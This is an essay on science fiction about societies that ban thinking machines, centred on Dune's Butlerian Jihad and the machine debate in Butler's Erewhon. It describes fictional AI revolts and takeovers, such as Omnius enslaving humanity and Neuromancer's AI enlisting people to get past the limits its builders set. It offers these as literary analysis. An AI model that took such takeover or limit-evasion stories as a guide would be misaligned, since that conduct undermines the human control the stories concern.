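# Fictional worlds that banned thinking machines

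## Stories about worlds that banned thinking machines

Some science fiction takes place in societies that can build artificial minds, or once could, and have permanently outlawed them. The best-known is the far-future empire of *Dune* (Herbert, 1965), whose people destroyed their computers and robots in a revolt, the Butlerian Jihad, about ten thousand years before the story begins. The first chapter introduces the law. A Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit, an order of women with highly trained powers of observation, holds a poisoned needle to the neck of Paul Atreides, a duke's fifteen-year-old son, while he keeps his hand in a box that causes terrible pain. She wants to find out whether he is human, by which she means able to master an animal's urge to pull away. When Paul asks afterwards why she tests for humans, she answers that it is to set them free. She explains that people once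 handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of freedom, but other people who had machines enslaved them. Paul recites the commandment that resulted: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a man's mind." She recognises the line from the Orange Catholic Bible, their civilisation's scripture, but says it should forbid machines that "counterfeit" a human mind.

Nobody in the room argues for or against the rule. It is ancient and holy, Paul knows it by heart, and only its wording is in question. Their world oddly combines starships, floating lamps and a device that produces pain without injury with dukes, fiefs, an emperor and a castle that one family has held for twenty-six generations. It has no computers, so schools train people to do the work instead. Paul has already studied with his father's mentat, a person who does the calculation and analysis that computers once did.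 O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert*, a 1981 critical study, treats the Jihad as the fundamental fact of the empire's history. That seems right, because the mentats, the navigators who guide ships between the stars and the Bene Gesserit all owe their importance to the absence of computers.

Herbert calls the forbidden devices "thinking machines", meaning computers or robots that do the work of a human mind, and the term works well enough for other writers' settings. *Dune notes*, an annotated collection of passages from the series, reproduces the novel's glossary entry on the Jihad, which describes a crusade of 93 years against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". People usually quote the entry's wording, "a human mind", rather than Paul's, "a man's mind". Herbert wrote six Dune novels, published from 1965 to 1985. After his death, his son Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson added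 many more, including prequels that retell the Jihad as a war against a ruling machine. Herbert's novels and these prequels give different reasons for the ban, so it matters which a commentator has in mind.

### What counts as a permanent ban

A permanent ban is one that its makers intend to last for good, while a pause ends on a set date or when someone meets a condition. The open letter on AI that many technologists signed in March 2023 requested a pause, asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The commandment in *Dune* has no end date or condition. A ban intended to be permanent still counts as one if it later fails. In *Star Trek: Picard*, the interstellar Federation repeals its ban on synthetic life-forms by the end of the first season, but it had set no point at which the ban would lapse.

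The definition also requires that people could have thinking machines but refuse them. Some settings superficially resemble Dune's but do not qualify, because artificial intelligence cannot exist there. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature vary across the galaxy, and true artificial intelligence does not work in the region that includes Earth. Vinge's later novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) follows interstellar traders who count AI among the "Failed Dreams", projects that earlier civilisations pursued for centuries without success. The traders have no objection to thinking machines and would buy one if they could.

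Stories of machine revolt often include no ban, but they cause more confusion because many fictional bans follow a revolt. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers rise up and exterminate humanity, so no one is left to pass a ban. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL kills all but one of a spaceship's crew. The survivor disconnects HAL, but the film doesn't mention the law on Earth.

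The Noon Universe, the shared setting of several Soviet novels by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, is one of a few borderline cases. The fan-written wiki TV Tropes includes it in its list of fictional AI bans. Engineers there once switched on a computer called the Massachusetts Machine, and within four minutes its progress frightened them into shutting it down. The prohibition covers only that machine, but nobody on Earth has dared to build another, so whether to call this a ban is largely a matter of taste.

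### The main works

The ten works below cover most of the range of fictional bans. The rules and reasons given for the two games, the two television series and *The Algebraist* come from TV Tropes, which is useful for plots but can be imprecise in its wording. For instance, its entry for *Neuromancer* lists the offence as creating a fully self-aware machine, but in William Gibson's novel the police step in when an AI starts to make itself smarter.

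| Work | Date | What the society forbids | Reason in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Erewhon*, novel by Samuel Butler | 1872 | Machinery in use for less than 271 years, and all new invention | A scholar's book convinced the country that machines would supplant humanity |
| Robot stories by Isaac Asimov | From 1940; the ban is in *I, Robot* (1950) | Robots on Earth, except for research | Unions feared for jobs, and some religious groups objected |
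| *Dune*, novel by Frank Herbert | 1965 | Machines in the likeness of a human mind, computers included | People gave up their thinking to machines, and the machines' owners enslaved them |
| *Neuromancer*, novel by William Gibson | 1984 | AI that grows beyond set limits; lesser AI is legal under supervision | Fear of a mind that no one could control |
| *Warhammer 40,000*, tabletop game | 1987 | All machine intelligence | Humanity's own machines nearly wiped it out |
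| *Battlestar Galactica*, television series | 2003 | AI research and, for a time, networked computers | A war with the Cylons, robots that humans had built |
| *The Algebraist*, novel by Iain M. Banks | 2004 | All AI, across several neighbouring star empires | A war with machines, which the ruling power may have staged |
| *Mass Effect*, video game | 2007 | True AI; simpler "virtual intelligences" are legal | The geth, a race of machines, rose up and killed millions of their makers |
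| Sun Eater novels by Christopher Ruocchio | From 2018 | Artificial intelligence, which the empire's church treats as demonic | Thinking machines once ruled over people |
| *Star Trek: Picard*, television series | 2020 | Synthetic life-forms | Synthetic workers destroyed the colonies and shipyards on Mars, apparently in a revolt |

In the four oldest works, no machine has rebelled. Butler's Erewhonians are persuaded by an argument, while Asimov's Earth acts more out of irritation and fear. In Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), Susan Calvin, a psychologist of robots, recalls that labour unions opposed the competition for jobs and that some religious people had "superstitious objections". Opposition grew once robots could talk. Before any general ban, New York passes an ordinance that keeps robots off the streets between sunset and sunrise. Calvin later says that between 2003 and 2007 most governments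 banned robots on Earth for any purpose except research, a line quoted in Shmoop's *I, Robot Rules and Order Quotes*, part of an online study guide. Asimov added this history when he revised his 1940 story "Robbie" for the book.

From *Warhammer 40,000* onward, every ban in the table follows an attack by machines, or what people believe is one. Ten well-known titles are not a representative sample, and someone could no doubt find an early story in which a ban follows a robot war. Still, a war with machines seems to have become the standard explanation. TV Tropes describes the whole category as starting after humanity has barely won such a war. *Dune* itself adopted this explanation in the prequels of 2002 to 2004, which gave the Jihad a machine tyrant to fight.

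Writers who invent a ban don't always approve of it. Calvin calls the opposition to robots "quite ridiculous", which is close to Asimov's own view. He thought the fear of robots was misplaced and wrote most of his robot stories to show how useful they could be. According to TV Tropes, *The Algebraist* presents its ban as ill-conceived and hypocritical, because the authorities who hunt down old AIs still build new ones in emergencies.

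The societies in the table set very different limits on machines. Narrow AI does one kind of task well but has no general ability to think or plan. A chess program, for example, can beat every living player but cannot do anything else. Superintelligence far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, presumably including the design of better AI. Between the two are machines with roughly the general ability of a person, like the robots in most films. The law in *Mass Effect* allows relatively simple systems called virtual intelligences, which are not self-aware and cannot learn beyond their programming. The police in *Neuromancer* tolerate fairly capable machines but worry about the step towards superintelligence. *Erewhon* sets by far the lowest threshold, and its law covers even devices that nobody would call intelligent.

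Human enhancement means raising human ability, whether by training, drugs, breeding, surgery or genetic change. It comes up often in these stories because someone still has to do the work of the banned machines. In *Dune*, mentats rely on training, navigators rely on both training and a drug called melange, and the Bene Gesserit keep breeding records that go back many generations. The solution in *Warhammer 40,000* is uglier. Its servitors do the work of robots and contain human parts, some from criminals whose minds the authorities have erased. But TV Tropes lists one setting, the Terran Confederacy, that outlaws the genetic engineering of intelligent beings along with AI.

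### Why writers find a ban useful

If computers keep improving, then in a story set thousands of years ahead they will fly the ships, plan the wars, catch the liars and probably govern, leaving the human characters very little to decide. Banks accepted this in his novels about the Culture, a rich and peaceful civilisation in which vastly intelligent machines run nearly everything, and he set many of the plots at its edges, among agents and outsiders. Vinge instead changed the laws of physics in his fictional universe. A ban takes the writer far less effort, since a line or two of history is enough, and readers accept it without any technical explanation because they know that societies forbid things.

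Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* applies this to Herbert. Despite its headline, the article holds that he did not necessarily intend the Jihad as a warning, and that it was a clever way to avoid far-future AI and write about power, gender and the structure of societies. Inverse's *Robots Don't Do Spice* (2020) similarly holds that keeping the robots in the distant past allowed the original books to be about humans.

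Neither article reports Herbert saying this, so the claim is an inference from the novels. It seems sound, because a scene in the second chapter of *Dune* only works with a jealous and frightened man doing a computer's job. Baron Harkonnen goes over a plot to destroy Paul's family, much of it devised by his mentat, Piter de Vries. A computer would only have delivered the plan, but Piter also gloats over it, taunts his employer, eats costly melange like candy and wants Paul's mother as his reward. He knows that the Baron will have him killed as soon as he stops being useful. The Baron complains to his nephew that a mentat comes in a human body, "a serious drawback", and wonders whether the ancients had the right idea with their thinking machines.

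O'Reilly sees the ban as more than a way to keep machines out of the story. In his reading, the Jihad led to a "new science of the subjective". He writes that people today trust a thermometer over their own sense of being ill and a calculator over their own arithmetic, while the schools that arose after the Jihad teach their students to rely on trained perception. On this account, Herbert removed computers to explore what people could become without them. This fits what the Reverend Mother tells Paul, that the revolt "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop. The two readings are compatible, since both put human beings at the centre and they differ mainly over how much Herbert cared about the machines.

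Herbert's own remarks about the threat from computers are mixed. *Dune notes* quotes *Without Me You're Nothing*, his later book about home computers, which dismisses the idea that computer intelligence will one day defeat human intelligence as good drama, "but it ain't gonna happen". This suggests that he found the ban convenient for his plot and didn't worry about robots. Yet O'Reilly describes a 1968 newspaper article in which Herbert imagined a violent revolt against computers at the turn of the century, so the idea also interested him apart from its use in a plot.

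Other writers keep the machines in the story as contraband. In *Battlestar Galactica*, the colonies have dropped their old rule against networked computers. Commander Adama is one of the few who still refuse to have them aboard, and his warship is one of the few to survive when the Cylons attack. *Neuromancer* follows an attempt to break the ban. An AI wants to merge with its counterpart and become something greater, but its builders have made it unable to complete the last step itself, so it has to recruit a washed-up hacker and a hired fighter to do it.

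## Samuel Butler's argument for destroying machines

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, a book persuades the Erewhonians to give up their machines. Butler, whose surname Herbert seems to have borrowed for the Butlerian Jihad, had been working on that book's argument for nine years when the novel came out. In 1859 he refused to become a clergyman and emigrated to New Zealand, where he raised sheep and read Darwin's new *Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines" under the pen name Cellarius.

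The letter is in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection of his New Zealand journalism. He compares the lever, which he treats as the ancestor of all machines, with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest steamship, and asks where such rapid development will end. He answers that people are creating their own successors, which will be free of greed, jealousy and guilty conscience. People will be to these machines what horses and dogs are to people, and will probably live better than they do now. Butler nevertheless calls for "war to the death", in which people destroy every machine and return to their primeval condition. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he replies that the objection proves their servitude has already begun. This reply is somewhat unfair, since he would count both agreement and disagreement in his favour.

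Two years later the *Press* printed another of his articles, "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), in which he corrects "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself. He argues that machines are extra limbs that people have added to their own bodies, rather than a rival race. He used both articles in *Erewhon*, which he published anonymously in 1872. He expanded the first into "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that led the country to destroy its machinery, and the second into the only serious reply to it.

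### The argument step by step

In *Erewhon*, Butler presents the treatise as a translation by the narrator, a young sheep farmer who found the country after crossing a mountain range. Its Erewhonian author starts with the early earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust. An observer who knew no science would have said it could never produce a conscious creature. So machines could still become conscious, even though they have little or no consciousness now. He adds that nobody can say where consciousness begins. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall to the window, as if it knew what it wanted. Either behaviour like this involves some consciousness, in which case the better machines may already have a trace of it, or people descended from things that had none, in which case conscious machines could descend from today's.

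This shows that conscious machines are possible but gives little reason to expect them, since a great deal of matter has stayed mindless for as long as the earth has existed. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, objects more harshly that this step denies that nature works the same way at all times, which science has to assume. That seems unfair, because new arrangements of matter can have new properties under unchanged laws, and the Erewhonian author later insists that the same causes always have the same effects.

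The author worries most about how fast machines are developing. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, while machines have made enormous strides in the last thousand. He fears no existing machine, only the rate at which machines are turning into something else. He expects no comparable advance in human powers, and he calls this difference in speed "the most alarming feature in the case".

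The argument doesn't require a conscious machine. A device that calculates better than any person is a rival at calculation whether or not it feels anything, and the author points out that "sum-engines" never drop a figure. The argument's weakness is that it assumes rapid improvement will continue. Improvement can level off, and he considers this only briefly, when he imagines someone saying that the steam engine has already found its final form. He answers that this is too good to be true. He also talks of changes over twenty thousand or a hundred thousand years, which makes it harder to see why anyone should destroy machines now.

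Some of his friends object that machines cannot breed. He replies that red clover can't either unless a humble bee carries its pollen, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. People help machines reproduce as the bee helps clover. He accepts that no steam engine has ever built another, but says that each part has its own "breeders", machines that make only that part, and that putting the parts together is a separate stage of the process.

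The comparison is clever, but people could presumably stop building engines, whereas bees cannot decide to let clover die out. The treatise's best answer to this is in a passage on competition. Animals improve because they struggle with one another. Machines cannot do this, so people struggle on their behalf. Anyone who neglects the best machines falls behind those who use them and suffers for it, so a manufacturer who would rather stop still has good reason to carry on. This seems to be the strongest point in the treatise because it doesn't depend on machines being conscious or on engines resembling animals.

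Other critics say that machines will always be servants, because people scrap any machine that stops being useful. The author replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Stokers already feed engines much as cooks feed people, and many miners, merchants and sailors spend their lives supplying the coal. He thinks humans would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every tool, down to knives and clothing, and the knowledge of how to make more. He expects machines to take over without a battle. Most people will accept each change for the cheaper food and better clothes it brings, and their bondage will arrive too gradually for anyone to notice. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, cited *Erewhon* in about 1951 when he wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

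The examples in "The Book of the Machines" mostly show dependence, which is not the same as having a master. People would die much sooner without air than without machines, yet nobody thinks that air rules them. A master needs something like aims of its own, so here the argument does depend on consciousness, or at least on will. The book responds by denying that people have free will either. An engine driver can stop the train at any time, but he only wants to stop where his employers tell him to, because they pay for his food and warmth, just as the engine runs only if someone feeds it. This comparison makes the driver no freer than the engine, but it doesn't show that the engine is his master. Atmore also points out a contradiction, since the book elsewhere describes machines as if they chose to misbehave, turning "churlish" and refusing to work when people neglect them.

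Even if no machine wants anything, people may still lose the practical ability to live without machines. This weaker claim also explains the author's urgency. He admits that steam power already supports a larger population than the country could otherwise feed, and that withdrawing it suddenly would bring anarchy. Every year of delay makes the withdrawal worse, so he wants people to destroy the more advanced machines while they still can, though he concedes that these are harmless in themselves. The strength of his argument depends almost entirely on how quickly machines improve and people come to need them. If both happen slowly, a later generation could make the decision with little extra hardship and a much better idea of the danger.

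Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, says the treatise was inflammatory because of its teaching on machine consciousness. Perhaps so, but an Erewhonian who rejected that teaching would still have had reason to worry about speed, competition and dependence. Consciousness matters more to whether a machine takeover would be bad. If the machines became the serene and sinless beings of the 1863 letter, someone could argue that the takeover would improve the world. The Erewhonian author knows people who hold a similar view. They expect to be comfortable under the machines, and they think it foolish to refuse a benefit merely because someone else gains more.

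He has no real answer to them. He says that he has nothing in common with such people and that the idea of anything surpassing his race fills him with horror. He adds that he would feel the same horror, and lose all self-respect, if he believed that even one of his ancestors a million years ago was not human. Butler probably meant his readers to notice how strange this is, coming from someone who has just argued from evolution for three chapters and said that the human body took its present shape over many millions of years.

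### The reply that lost

One writer replies that a machine is only a supplementary limb. A spade lengthens the forearm, an umbrella is an organ for keeping off the rain, and a man's memory "goes in his pocket-book". Other animals' limbs are all part of their bodies, while many of people's limbs are detached and spread around the world. A train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Since machines are parts of people on this view, it makes no sense to fear that machines will replace them.

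He then argues that if machines are limbs, the rich have more limbs than the poor, and a man who can hire a special train is a more highly organised creature than one who has to walk. He starts a custom of classifying men by their horse-power, and finds that only millionaires have the full set of limbs.

Butler reports only that people thought the other writer had the best of it, but the text suggests some reasons why this side lost. The reply never addresses how quickly machines develop, which could be a problem even if they are limbs. The writer also worries that the human body might wither until a man was "nothing but soul and mechanism", which is close to what his opponent fears. His admiration for millionaires is unlikely to have won over people who weren't rich. The better argument may not have won, since the narrator describes the Erewhonians as easily led by any philosopher with a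 reputation for learning.

Allen doubts that the two books really disagree, and they do share a good deal. The first author also believes that tools made people what they are, so he does not call for destroying every machine, as Butler had in 1863. But the two would give opposite advice about the next invention. The second author would welcome it as growth, while the first would dread it as a step towards replacement. Which of them is right may depend on the machine, because a machine is less like a limb when it needs a person less to work it. A spade does nothing unless someone digs with it, so it is easy to think of as part of an arm. A steam engine burns its own fuel, and the first author stresses that many machines now have "stomachs of their own", whereas the spade and the plough relied on the stomach of a man or a horse.

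### The cutoff date, the war and the museums

The treatise ends with a demand to destroy every improvement made in the last three hundred years. The writer would have preferred five hundred but knew he would have to compromise. The Erewhonians then argued for several years over a kind of mangle, a laundry press popular with washerwomen. They finally ruled it dangerous and set the limit at 271 years, just far enough back to include it. Some other fictional bans use different kinds of rules, but a cutoff date has the advantage that nobody has to judge each machine separately. The Erewhonians lost that advantage because they argued over a single machine and then chose the date to fit.

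In the machine chapters, civil war breaks out in reaction to the destruction of the machines. According to an earlier chapter, this reaction very nearly succeeded. The machinists and the anti-machinists fought for many years, and the narrator hears that the war halved the population. The anti-machinists won and treated their opponents so severely that no trace of opposition remained.

The Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion, who teach at Erewhon's Colleges of Unreason, insisted that the anti-machinists use every known improvement in the art of war, and several new weapons were invented during the fighting. After the anti-machinists won, the same professors stopped them from following their principles to the logical conclusion, so the country still has some mechanical appliances. Butler is making fun of universities here, but the problem is real. People who want to abolish a powerful technology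 may first have to defeat others who still use it. The military advantage doesn't seem to have lasted. By the narrator's time Erewhon has no gunpowder, and he ends the novel in London, raising money to send a gunboat up one of its rivers and carry its people off to work for sugar growers in Queensland.

After their victory, the anti-machinists wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and all treatises on mechanics. About three hundred years later, feelings had cooled, and only a lunatic would have thought of bringing back the forbidden inventions. Scholars began looking for surviving fragments and working out what each machine had done, as an English antiquary might study Druid monuments. They recovered the old knowledge so completely that the narrator is surprised. By then the people who understood the machines had no wish to use them, so the ban no longer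 depended on ignorance.

The narrator sees the results of this work before he learns the history. Officials search him when he arrives and are plainly upset to find his watch. A magistrate leads him to the town museum, which is full of broken machinery: rusted pieces of steam engines, an old railway carriage and a case of clocks and watches. The magistrate calms down only when the narrator signals that he should put the watch in with the others. The treatise itself uses the watch as an example of how machines evolve, since it is a small and elegant descendant of earlier, clumsy clocks. The narrator at first takes the magistrate's expression for fear, but it turns out to be hatred. A new machine that works still provokes some of that hatred, although the old ones have become harmless curiosities.

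### What Butler meant by it

Some early reviewers took the machine chapters as an attack on Darwin, because they seemed to ridicule his theory by using it to show that steam engines would one day rule the world. In his preface to the second edition, dated June 1872, Butler said that nothing could be further from his intention. He hinted that his target was a different book, which he refused to name but criticized for "the specious misuse of analogy".

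Samuel Butler named the target of his satire in a private letter to Charles Darwin on 11 May 1872, saying that he was aiming at "Butler's analogy". The editors' notes identify this as *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler, who compared God's government in the Bible with the order of nature to argue that God had created both. Samuel Butler told Darwin that the theory of machines supplanting people was "obviously absurd" and that he had first worked it out "for mere fun". Later he saw that it could show how easily a little ingenuity makes an absurd idea plausible. He had kept quiet about the target partly because *Erewhon* was heterodox enough already, and partly because he thought the joke was funnier unexplained.

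This is good evidence but not conclusive, because Butler revered Darwin and was writing to apologise to him. In a letter of 30 May 1872, after a visit to the Darwins, he was still keen to assure Darwin that he had intended "no villainy by the machines". By his own account, he also had the idea before he thought of satirising Joseph Butler, so that satire doesn't explain why he wrote the 1863 letter.

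Allen is sceptical of the disclaimers and says that a satirist who expects readers to miss his point is working in the wrong genre. He cites a later book in which Butler says that everything else he wrote on biology developed out of the machine chapters. Those biological works argue seriously that no sharp line separates living from lifeless matter. The zoologist Marcus Hartog, who introduced the 1910 edition of Butler's *Unconscious Memory*, also thought that the Book of the Machines foreshadowed the later theory.

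Atmore thinks it unclear how seriously Butler expected readers to take *Erewhon*. He reads the machine chapters as a satire on reasoning by analogy, including Darwin's comparison between natural selection and animal breeding, though he finds the book less hostile to Darwin than people usually suppose. The rest of the novel partly supports this reading. In the next two chapters, a prophet convinces the Erewhonians not to eat animals because they are fellow creatures, and a philosopher then extends the principle to vegetables. The narrator says the whole country would have starved within a year if the philosopher had got his way. He treats the destruction of the machines as another case of people harming themselves because someone argued well.

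Still, Butler could give a ridiculous character an opinion he held himself. In his 1901 preface, he says that the philosopher of vegetable rights outlines Butler's own theory of life, which he believed "to be quite sound". He traces that theory to his second newspaper article about machines, which treats them as limbs. So he seems to have ended up much closer to the losing side of the Erewhonian debate, and neither his letters to Darwin nor his prefaces suggest that he ever wanted machines destroyed.

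## Why Dune's people banned thinking machines

Characters in Frank Herbert's six Dune novels recall that people once let machines do their thinking, which gave whoever controlled the machines power over everyone else. In the prequels by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson, the machines themselves rule. A computer program called Omnius takes over most inhabited planets, enslaves humanity for centuries and finally loses a war against humans.

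Frank Herbert died in 1986 without writing a history of the Jihad. His novels contain scattered remarks about it, most a sentence or two long. *Dune notes* uses many of these to argue that the Jihad was not a robot uprising. That conclusion is probably right, although some of the arguments are much better than others.

### The evidence in the six novels

Gaius Helen Mohiam, the Reverend Mother who tests Paul, gives the clearest explanation. In her speech after the test, which Barnes & Noble reproduces in a sample chapter, she blames humanity's enslavement on "other men with machines". In her account, people voluntarily gave up their thinking to machines that had no aims of their own, and other people took advantage.

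Mohiam belongs to an order that manipulates people, but Paul can hear whether speakers believe what they say, and he detects no lie. She could also be mistaken about events ten thousand years in the past, though this is less likely because a Reverend Mother carries the memories of her female ancestors, some of whom must have lived through the revolt. She doesn't tell Paul who the enslavers were or whether she means slavery literally. Popular Science describes them as a class of technocrats who came to rule all of society. That is a reasonable guess, but Mohiam says only that they were men with machines.

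An appendix to *Dune* on the history of religion describes the Jihad as "two generations of chaos". The masses overthrew "the god of machine-logic" and adopted a new principle, "Man may not be replaced." A god of this kind has power only while people believe in it, so the phrase would be a strange description of a computer with an army. *Dune notes* adds that the principle would be an odd response to a murderous machine, since a ban on machines that act independently would have been enough. This is a fair point, though survivors of a war sometimes draw broader lessons from it than they need to.

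The glossary dates the Jihad from 201 B.G. to 108 B.G., counting back from the founding of the Spacing Guild, which controls travel between the stars. It lists "conscious robots" among the crusade's targets. This phrase is the book's best evidence for a robot war, because conscious robots could presumably have had aims of their own. But the entry doesn't mention anything the robots did, and people can also turn on machines that have served them well, as Asimov's Earth did.

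In the sequel *Dune Messiah* (1969), Paul's sister Alia practises against a fencing machine, a fashionable possession that still carries "the taint of old immorality". The narrator explains that "they'd been guided by an artificial intelligence" before the Jihad. "They" most naturally means the fencing machines, which once had computer brains, because the surrounding sentences are about them. *Dune notes* seems to misread "they" as human beings, and remarks that "guided" would be a very mild word for slavery under Omnius. The passage also says that an "aura of aristocratic vice" surrounds such devices, so people evidently remember thinking machines as things that the rich owned.

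In *Children of Dune* (1976), Alia no longer trusts her husband, the mentat Duncan Idaho, and longs for "a compliant machine" to advise her instead. She reflects that "you could never distrust a machine". *Dune notes* argues formally that if Omnius had existed, Alia would know from her inherited memories of the Jihad that a powerful artificial intelligence once enslaved humanity. She would then have to believe both that such machines are trustworthy and that they are not. The passage is better evidence of Herbert's intentions than of Alia's memories. A desperate person can easily wish for something that her own memories should warn her against, but Herbert would probably have drawn attention to the irony if he had had a machine tyrant in mind.

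Paul's son Leto II, who later rules the empire for about 3,500 years, has inherited memories too. In one of them he is setting out on the Jihad and hears a preacher in a wooden hall lit by flames. The preacher says that humans must set their own guidelines because machines cannot do it for them. He uses computer slang, calling the Jihad a "dump program", and promises to dump the things "which destroy us as humans". *Dune notes* doubts that anyone facing extermination would talk like this. But wartime speakers often say that the enemy threatens a way of life as well as lives, so the preacher's tone is weak evidence that people weren't facing extermination. His complaint is better evidence, because it is about who should decide how people live.

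In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Leto says that the Jihad's target was "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". He says that "humans had set those machines to usurp our sense of beauty" and the "necessary selfdom" from which people make judgements. Like Mohiam, he holds humans responsible for what the machines did. He is better placed than any other character to know what happened, and he mentions no machine ruler.

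He doesn't define a machine-attitude, but a passage elsewhere in the novels describes an official who has one even though the Jihad got rid of the machines. The official's gods are "Routine and Records". He repeats the Butlerian rule about machines, yet everything he does suggests that he prefers machines to people and statistics to individuals. He relies on mentats and enormous filing systems and has no need of a computer.

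*God Emperor* also describes the Ixians, engineers from the planet Ix who sell devices close to the limit of the law. In a passage quoted in Great Books Guy's *Book Review God Emperor of Dune 1981 by Frank Herbert* (2025), the Ixians make devices "in the image of the mind", which is "the very thing which had ignited the Jihad's destruction and slaughter". *Dune notes* concludes that people revolted because they found the likeness itself abhorrent. That is the simplest reading, but the quoted sentence would also make sense if such machines had been built first and had rebelled later.

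Most of these passages are therefore weak evidence on their own, and much of the case depends on what they leave out. Mohiam's "other men" and Leto's "humans had set those machines" are stronger evidence, because both characters explicitly say that people were responsible. Herbert published the two lines sixteen years apart, so he doesn't seem to have changed his mind.

### Slavery and dependence

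Mohiam and Leto both blame people, but she objects that some people used machines to enslave others, while he objects that people let machines take over their taste and judgement, which could be a loss even if nobody exploited it. Popular Science covers the first complaint well when it says that people feared those who designed and controlled the AI more than the AI itself. It mentions overreliance only to explain how those designers and controllers became a ruling class.

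Giving machines to everyone could have fixed the problem of a few people owning them all, but it would have made Leto's problem worse, because everyone could then have stopped thinking. The commandment also fits Leto's complaint better than the complaint about ownership. It forbids machines that resemble a human mind, whoever owns them, and it would not stop a tyrant from owning guns. "Man may not be replaced" is likewise about what machines do, not who profits from them.

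Mohiam's short speech mentions both dependence and domination, and Herbert probably saw the two as connected. O'Reilly quotes an essay in which Herbert criticises Asimov's *Foundation* stories, where a secret group of scholars guides the course of history. Herbert objects to the stories' assumption that a "scientific aristocracy" knows best which course humanity should take. People who have stopped judging for themselves will find it hard to resist such an aristocracy, or even to notice that they should, so dependence makes domination easier.

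### The war against Omnius

In the prequels, humanity has become complacent and relies on machines for nearly everything. Twenty ambitious people, who call themselves the Titans, exploit this to seize power. They rule for about a century and have their brains moved into mechanical bodies to live indefinitely. One of them gives too much control to Omnius, the artificial intelligence that helps them govern, and it overthrows them all. Omnius then rules most of humanity for about nine hundred years, with the Titans as its resentful generals.

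Serena Butler, the daughter of a leader of the free planets, becomes a prisoner of Erasmus, an independent robot who dissects human beings to understand them. Erasmus finds her infant son a nuisance and kills him in front of her. The murder starts a revolt among the slaves on Earth, and Serena becomes the priestess of the movement. The human fleet wins its first victory by destroying Earth with nuclear weapons. The humans win the war after almost a century of fighting.

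Mohiam's speech can fit this history. People gave up their thinking, and the Titans were other people with machines who enslaved them. But by the time of the Jihad, the Titans had been taking orders from Omnius for centuries, so an explanation that mentions only the Titans covers the original conquest and leaves out the ruler people revolted against. Leto's explanation is even harder to fit, since nobody "set" Omnius to rule, and robots were dissecting people, which was a more urgent reason to revolt than the loss of their sense of beauty.

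The prequels do show that one argument against Omnius is weak, because people can tire of any war, even one for survival. In one of Herbert's last two novels, Odrade, a leader of the Bene Gesserit, thinks of "mob motivation" as the force behind the Jihad. *Dune notes* takes this as evidence against Omnius, arguing that people need no motivation to fight for survival. But in the second book of the trilogy, the humans are so weary that Serena goes to the machines' capital and provokes Omnius into making her a martyr, so that they will keep fighting.

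The best evidence that Herbert took killer machines seriously comes from *God Emperor*. Leto's long tyranny is part of a plan, the Golden Path, to save humanity from extinction. He makes Siona, a young rebel descended from his sister, see the future his plan is meant to prevent. She sees "seeking machines" approaching from every side, smells blood and entrails, and watches the last people cower in burrows. *Dune notes*, though hostile to the prequels, connects this vision with Leto's thoughts about Ixian attempts to build self-guided hunting weapons that can adapt, and accepts that such machines would have killed everyone.

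This vision shows that machines could attack humanity in Herbert's universe, so his novels are not only about human power. But the attack is a possible future, more than thirteen thousand years after the Jihad, and the vision doesn't show what, if anything, the machines want. A weapon that finds its own targets could exterminate humanity without wanting to rule it, whereas Omnius governs planets and keeps slaves. If a similar war had already happened, Leto would remember it, and he would have had good reason to mention it to Siona or include it when he explained the Jihad.

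### Frank Herbert's notes

Brian Herbert and Anderson say that they worked partly from Frank Herbert's notes. In an interview with Amazon that *Dune notes* reproduces, Brian Herbert recalls that his father's lawyer found the keys to two safe-deposit boxes, which held notes for a seventh Dune novel. Anderson adds that Brian then found boxes marked "Dune Notes" while clearing out his garage, and that the two used a lot of this material for their "House" books, an earlier set of prequels about the years just before *Dune*.

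The notes that Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson describe give little direct support to the story of the Jihad, because they were for a sequel to Frank Herbert's last Dune novel and for books set ten thousand years after the revolt. A letter on the official Dune website said that the pair used Frank Herbert's notes "as well as their own imaginations", so it is unclear where any particular idea came from.

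A better argument comes from Frank Herbert's outline for a seventh novel. Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson turned it into two books, *Hunters of Dune* (2006) and *Sandworms of Dune* (2007), in which the hidden enemy is Omnius, a machine ruler from the distant past, with the robot Erasmus at its side. If Frank Herbert had planned this ending, he must also have had a machine ruler in mind for that past.

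*Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), Frank Herbert's last novel, ends with an old couple, Daniel and Marty. Herbert presents them as highly advanced Face Dancers, who are artificial shape-changers, but the sequels reveal that they are Omnius and Erasmus. A fan quoted in *Dune notes* calls this a "blatant & irreconcilable contradiction". "Irreconcilable" is too strong, because a novelist can mislead readers before a twist. But this twist probably wasn't Herbert's, because it depends on two characters he hadn't introduced in six novels.

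Some fans even doubt that useful notes ever existed. They point to an essay in which Herbert says the story of *Dune* was all in his head until he typed it. Another fan replied that this is poor evidence, because Herbert could have started keeping notes for the later books. The pair may well have had a real outline and added Omnius themselves.

### *The Dune Encyclopedia* and *Dune: Prophecy*

*The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), published in Herbert's lifetime and with his approval, contains a third version of the Jihad. Willis McNelly, a professor at California State University, compiled it with 43 other contributors, and they wrote it as if they were scholars in the Dune universe. Its version is closer to Herbert's hints than the prequels' version is, but it places some of the blame on a machine.

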